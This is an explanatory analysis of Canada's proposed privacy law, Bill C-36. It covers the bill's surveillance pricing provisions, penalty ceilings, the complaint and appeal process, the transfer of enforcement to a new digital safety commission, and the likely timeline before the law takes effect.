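Solomon plans to have the new regulator issue guidance on what counts as surveillance pricing, and people could then file complaints based on it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026). He described C-36 as a "principle-based bill" that lets the regulator define rules "if the harms outweigh the benefits", according to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026). However, clause 76 provides for guidance, not binding rules, so a company accused of surveillance pricing could still argue that its prices satisfied clause 12.

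He decided against banning personal pricing outright because he did not want to "penalize people who are members of a rewards program", according to a Canadian Press story carried by CFJC Today. Avi Lewis, by then the NDP leader, called this argument a "red herring" that echoed retailers lobbying against a ban, and demanded a "full and immediate ban", according to Karadeglija (2026) of The Canadian Press.

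Manitoba's ban supports Lewis on the narrow point. It became law on 1 June 2026 and, according to the provincial government, prohibits retailers from using personal data to increase prices through algorithms. A ban on increases can still allow discounts for regular shoppers. It may also be easier to evade, since a store could raise its listed price for everyone and then give a discount to all but the customers it thinks will pay more. A general standard could cover that practice, which is a better argument for Solomon's approach than the one about rewards programs. But companies and shoppers would not know what was allowed until the guidance appeared.

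Some companies may change their behaviour sooner. Bennett Jones' *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* advises businesses that use personalized pricing or loyalty analytics to consider documenting and reviewing those practices now.

### What a breach could cost

The ceilings are the same as those in the privacy part of C-27:

| Type of breach | Ceiling | Firm with $50 million in revenue | Firm with $2 billion in revenue |
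|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of listed duties | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater | $10 million | $60 million |
| Most serious offences | $25 million or 5%, whichever is greater | $25 million | $100 million |

The fixed amounts are largest, relative to revenue, for smaller firms. For the firm with $50 million in revenue, the ceiling equals 20% of a year's revenue for penalties and 50% for offences. The percentages set the ceiling only when revenue exceeds about $333 million for penalties and $500 million for offences.

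The higher amount applies to offences, so a court would impose it after a conviction. The offences include knowingly failing to report a serious data breach, unlawfully re-identifying people, punishing a whistleblower and defying an order the Commission makes after a review. The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* wrongly describes the amount as a fine the new regulator could impose.

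The lower ceiling applies only to the duties listed in clause 113. These include the rules on consent, deletion and security, but not those on data mobility or risk assessments for data leaving Canada. A company that skipped an assessment could be ordered to carry one out, but could not be penalized for skipping it.

Actual penalties could be much lower than the ceilings, because the regulator would have to consider a company's ability to pay, its record and any profit from the breach. A company that showed it had exercised due diligence to prevent the breach would pay nothing.

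## Who would enforce the law, and when (June to December 2026)

Bill C-36 would give its new powers over companies to the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada, which does not exist yet. Dufresne's office, which oversees PIPEDA today, would no longer oversee the private sector. Unpublished reported that Solomon and officials confirmed this on the day they tabled the bill, and that the Privacy Commissioner would concentrate on how the federal government handles personal information. A month earlier, Dufresne had asked MPs for the powers to issue orders and impose penalties, both of which the bill would give to the new commission instead.

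### One regulator from two bills

Marc Miller, the culture minister, tabled Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, five days before Solomon tabled C-36. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would regulate social media and AI chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission with three to five full-time members. Bill C-36 would rename the commission, fix its membership at five and add privacy law to its work. Cabinet would designate one member other than the chair as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner (the data commissioner). The data commissioner and at least one other member would form a division to mediate complaints and approve industry codes of practice.

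The bills do not settle which minister the Commission would answer to, although the campaign group OpenMedia told supporters in *Fix Bill C-36* (2026) that it "reports directly to AI Minister Evan Solomon", who is also trying to attract AI investment. C-34 lets cabinet name any minister as responsible for the Commission, and its amendment to the federal finance law lists the heritage minister, Miller. If cabinet names nobody, the heritage minister is responsible for the online safety law and the industry minister for the PPCDA. Cabinet could give Solomon the privacy role by order, but the Commission might well answer to two ministers.

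OpenMedia's underlying worry has a firmer basis in clause 78. The Commission would have to consult the minister responsible for the PPCDA when it wrote guidance on its own enforcement, including when to start a case without a complaint and how to use penalties. The clause gives the minister a say in which kinds of case the Commission pursues, though not the power to decide a case.

The Commission would also be less independent of cabinet than the Privacy Commissioner, whose position rests on the Privacy Act:

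| | Privacy Commissioner | Members of the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Cabinet, after consulting party leaders and with the approval of both houses | Cabinet alone |
| Term | Seven years, renewable | Up to five years, renewable |
| Removal | Cabinet, for cause, if both houses ask for it | Cabinet, for cause |
| Pay | The same as a Federal Court judge | Set by cabinet |
| Annual report | To Parliament | To a minister, who must table it in Parliament |

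These are ordinary terms for a Canadian regulator. Members of the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) hold office in much the same way. Cabinet could not lawfully dismiss a member just for an unwelcome ruling, but it alone would choose the members and decide whether to reappoint them, and opposition parties would have no vote on either decision.

### From complaint to court

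If a clothing retailer refused without good reason to delete a customer's purchase history, the customer could complain in writing to the data commissioner under C-36. The commissioner would have to investigate unless one of 13 grounds for declining applied. Some are narrow, such as bad faith, but one covers any investigation the commissioner considers unnecessary in all the circumstances, which leaves a lot of discretion.

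The data commissioner would have much the same investigative powers as Dufresne has now. The case might end in mediation or in a compliance agreement, in which the retailer promises to change its practices. Otherwise, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the retailer had broken the law, the data commissioner would have to serve a notice of contravention describing the breach, any penalty and any proposed order. The retailer and the customer would each have at least 30 days to ask the Commission for a review. If neither did, the penalty and the order would take effect automatically.

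In a review, one or more other members of the Commission would decide whether the retailer had probably broken the law. They could confirm, change or cancel the penalty and the order. Either side could then appeal within 30 days to the Federal Court, which could substitute its own decision. This appeal is a stronger check than C-27's judicial review, in which a court usually asks whether a decision was reasonable, not whether it was right. Once the finding was final, the customer could sue for damages.

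She would have fewer options if the data commissioner declined to investigate or found no breach, because without a notice there would be nothing for the Commission to review or for her to appeal. She could ask the data commissioner to reconsider a refusal to investigate, or ask a court for judicial review. PIPEDA lets a complainant take the company itself to the Federal Court after the Privacy Commissioner reports, even if the report favours the company. C-36 removes that option, and she could generally sue for damages only if there had been a finding against the company, a conviction or a compliance agreement.

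Urgent cases could move much faster than they do now. The data commissioner could propose an interim order, the company would normally have 10 days to respond, and other members of the Commission would decide whether to impose it. Under these rules, the regulator in the Grok case could have sought a binding suspension of the image generator during the investigation.

### The dispute over the transfer

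The bill's critics object to the choice of regulator, but few object to these powers. In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, Geist (2026) called the transfer the bill's "biggest mistake". He argued that weak enforcement had been the main flaw in Canadian privacy law, and that the government was weakening enforcement again by giving the new powers to an "overloaded" body that would take years to set up.

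C-34 supports the claim about workload. It lists 31 subjects on which the Commission may make regulations. The Commission would also review platforms' safety plans, accredit outside researchers and handle complaints about sexual images of children and intimate images shared without consent. It would reasonably put those complaints ahead of a dispute over a mailing list. Funding could further favour online safety over privacy. Cabinet could charge platforms for the cost of online safety regulation, but the PPCDA has no equivalent charge, so privacy work would depend on the government's budget.

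In *Bill C-36 mixes the old with the new in Canada's privacy overhaul*, privacy lawyer Antoine Guilmain told Canadian Lawyer that the bill creates a "super regulator" that is "much closer to the government". He said the Privacy Commissioner's office had built expertise and a good reputation over 25 years, and that a new body would need time and effort to match them. The bill does not provide for moving the office's staff to the Commission.

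The government's main argument is that privacy and online safety overlap. Officials who briefed reporters gave children's data as an example, according to Unpublished. A rule that makes a platform suitable for a child's age may also limit the data it collects about that child, so one regulator could handle both. Miller made a similar point in the Government of Canada's announcement, calling privacy and online safety "shared priorities across government". The Grok case also fits, because a sexual deepfake is both a misuse of personal information and harmful content.

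But the transfer would separate other work that belongs together. In 2021 the Privacy Commissioner found that Clearview AI, which sold a facial recognition tool to police, had broken PIPEDA, and then that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had broken the Privacy Act by using the tool. Under C-36, those two investigations would fall to different regulators. Clause 80 lets the Commission make information-sharing agreements with the CRTC and the Commissioner of Competition, but Cabinet would have to add the Privacy Commissioner by regulation.

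The government had also just proposed another way to manage the overlap in C-34, which, as tabled, required the Commission to consult the Privacy Commissioner before issuing guidelines on age checks and to give reasons for rejecting any advice. Age checks can involve identity documents or face scans, so an outside opinion is useful. C-36 would repeal the duty to consult. The Commission would still have to consider privacy rights, but it would be judging the privacy risks of its own policy.

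OpenMedia wrote that "no comparable democracy" merges the two regulators in this way, and Guilmain said he knew of no similar model. Britain, Ireland and Australia keep them separate. The government therefore has no obvious example to copy, though this does not prove that a merger would fail.

Canadian provinces offer a working alternative to the federal transfer. British Columbia's privacy commissioner can issue binding orders, so a government does not need a new body to get stronger enforcement. David Loukidelis, who held that office from 1999 to 2010, enforced the province's public-sector privacy law and, from 2004, its private-sector one. The title of Geist's 2026 podcast interview with him, *Episode 275* of Law Bytes, calls the federal transfer "unnecessarily risky policy".

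A better argument for the Commission is that whoever investigates a company should not also have the last word on its penalty. C-27 used a separate tribunal for this. C-36 bars the data commissioner from hearing reviews, but a member who works with the data commissioner in the privacy division could still hear one. The Commission could also assign a review to a single member, so one colleague of the investigator could uphold a penalty worth 3% of a company's global revenue. C-36 does separate investigation from review, but less than C-27 did, so the appeal to the Federal Court has to provide the missing independence.

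OpenMedia also objects that enforcement would go to "a single member" of the Commission. That objection is weak when applied to investigations, because the Privacy Commissioner is also one person. The Commission would not have to follow courts' rules of evidence, but it would have to act fairly and publish its own rules. This is not unusual, since PIPEDA already lets the Privacy Commissioner accept evidence that a court would refuse.

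Secrecy is a more serious problem. The Commission could decide a review without a hearing, or hold all or part of a hearing in private. Department of Justice Canada's Charter Statement on Bill C-36, tabled on 19 August, says this balances openness against privacy and notes that the bill does not limit the openness of court proceedings. That is reasonable when the evidence includes someone's medical records. However, clause 110 requires the Commission to send its decision and reasons only to the complainant and the company. It could publish them in the public interest but would not have to. Many of the PPCDA's rules depend on what a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and other companies cannot learn how the Commission interprets that standard from unpublished decisions.

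### 2028 or 2030

Geist (2026), in *New Rights, New Powers, Long Delays*, counted seven steps before the reform could take effect and predicted no substantive change for Canadians until 2030 or later. The two bills set the legal order:

1. Parliament passes both C-34 and C-36.
2. Cabinet brings into force the section of C-34 that establishes the Commission.
3. Cabinet brings into force the part of C-36 that gives the Commission its privacy role.
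4. Cabinet brings the PPCDA into force and repeals PIPEDA's privacy rules.

Cabinet would have to take these steps in order, but it could take the last three on the same day. The practical work would take time because Cabinet would have to appoint members, and the Commission would have to hire investigators and write procedural rules and guidance. Some parts of the law, including data mobility and industry codes of practice, would also need regulations.

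Enforcement of online safety law would probably begin before enforcement of privacy law. C-34 lets the chair act alone until at least two other members are in office, but that clause mentions only C-34's own two acts, not the PPCDA. Because the chair cannot also be the data commissioner, privacy enforcement would need at least two appointments.

Solomon has given a shorter estimate. According to a summary in *Bill S-210*, a thread on the forum Politalk, he said in an interview that setting up the regulator and bringing the new laws fully into force might take roughly two years, and that PIPEDA would protect people in the meantime. If he was counting from the summer of 2026, that means mid-2028. Both his estimate and Geist's are consistent with BNN Bloomberg's report in June that the surveillance pricing rules were unlikely to take effect before 2028, since the report gave only an earliest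 date.

The timing of earlier federal laws supports Geist's view. Parliament passed Canada's anti-spam law in December 2010, and most of it took effect in July 2014. It passed PIPEDA's rules on reporting data breaches in June 2015, and they took effect in November 2018. Each wait lasted about three and a half years, and both sets of rules relied on existing regulators. If Parliament passed C-36 in mid-2027 and the government then took as long, the new law would take effect at the end of 2030.

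Quebec was somewhat faster. Law 25, passed in September 2021, set fixed dates for its main provisions, which took effect in three annual stages ending in September 2024. C-36 sets no dates, but cabinet could also bring the PPCDA into force in stages.

To meet Solomon's estimate, the government could recruit members and draft regulations while Parliament was still studying the bills. It could also start with the duties that need no regulations, such as those on consent. But if Parliament passed C-36 and C-34 died on the Order Paper, as C-27 did, the PPCDA could not take effect unless Parliament changed the law again.

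Dufresne's office would keep enforcing the law until the switch, when it would lose that role. C-36 does not specify what would happen to the office's open investigations of companies, and leaves transitional matters to cabinet regulations. The office may therefore find it hard to keep experienced staff or start long cases.

### Back in Parliament

The House rose for the summer without debating C-36. The bill's official record from the Parliament of Canada (2026), as of 25 August, shows first reading on 15 June and no activity at second reading. The government had moved much faster on Bill C-22, its lawful access bill. On 18 June, C-22 went through committee, report stage and third reading, with the committee's clause-by-clause review limited to 30 minutes, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026). The contrast shows how quickly the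 government could push through a bill it treated as urgent, but not that it was neglecting C-36, which was then only three days old.

David Fraser, a privacy lawyer at McInnes Cooper, wrote on his blog on 24 August that the fall session could be one of the most consequential in years for Canadian privacy and digital policy (Fraser, 2026). On 26 October Geist listed privacy reform among the digital bills that Parliament was debating, along with lawful access, social media rules and AI regulation. By early November the House had debated C-34 for three days and committee hearings were to follow, according to the title of a post by Geist. The progress of C-34 also mattered for C-36, because C-34 would create the regulator for C-36.

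The choice of regulator could reopen the argument that stalled C-27, in which the Conservatives wanted the Privacy Commissioner to have the powers that bill gave to a tribunal. C-36 drops the tribunal, but it also removes the Privacy Commissioner's existing role in the private sector, which C-27 would have strengthened.

OpenMedia is asking supporters to press their MPs to keep enforcement with the Privacy Commissioner. MPs would then have to rewrite much of Part 2 of the PPCDA, including the rules on who hears reviews, and Dufresne's office would need more money and staff. But the change would let MPs remove the link to C-34, so the new privacy law would no longer have to wait for the Commission.
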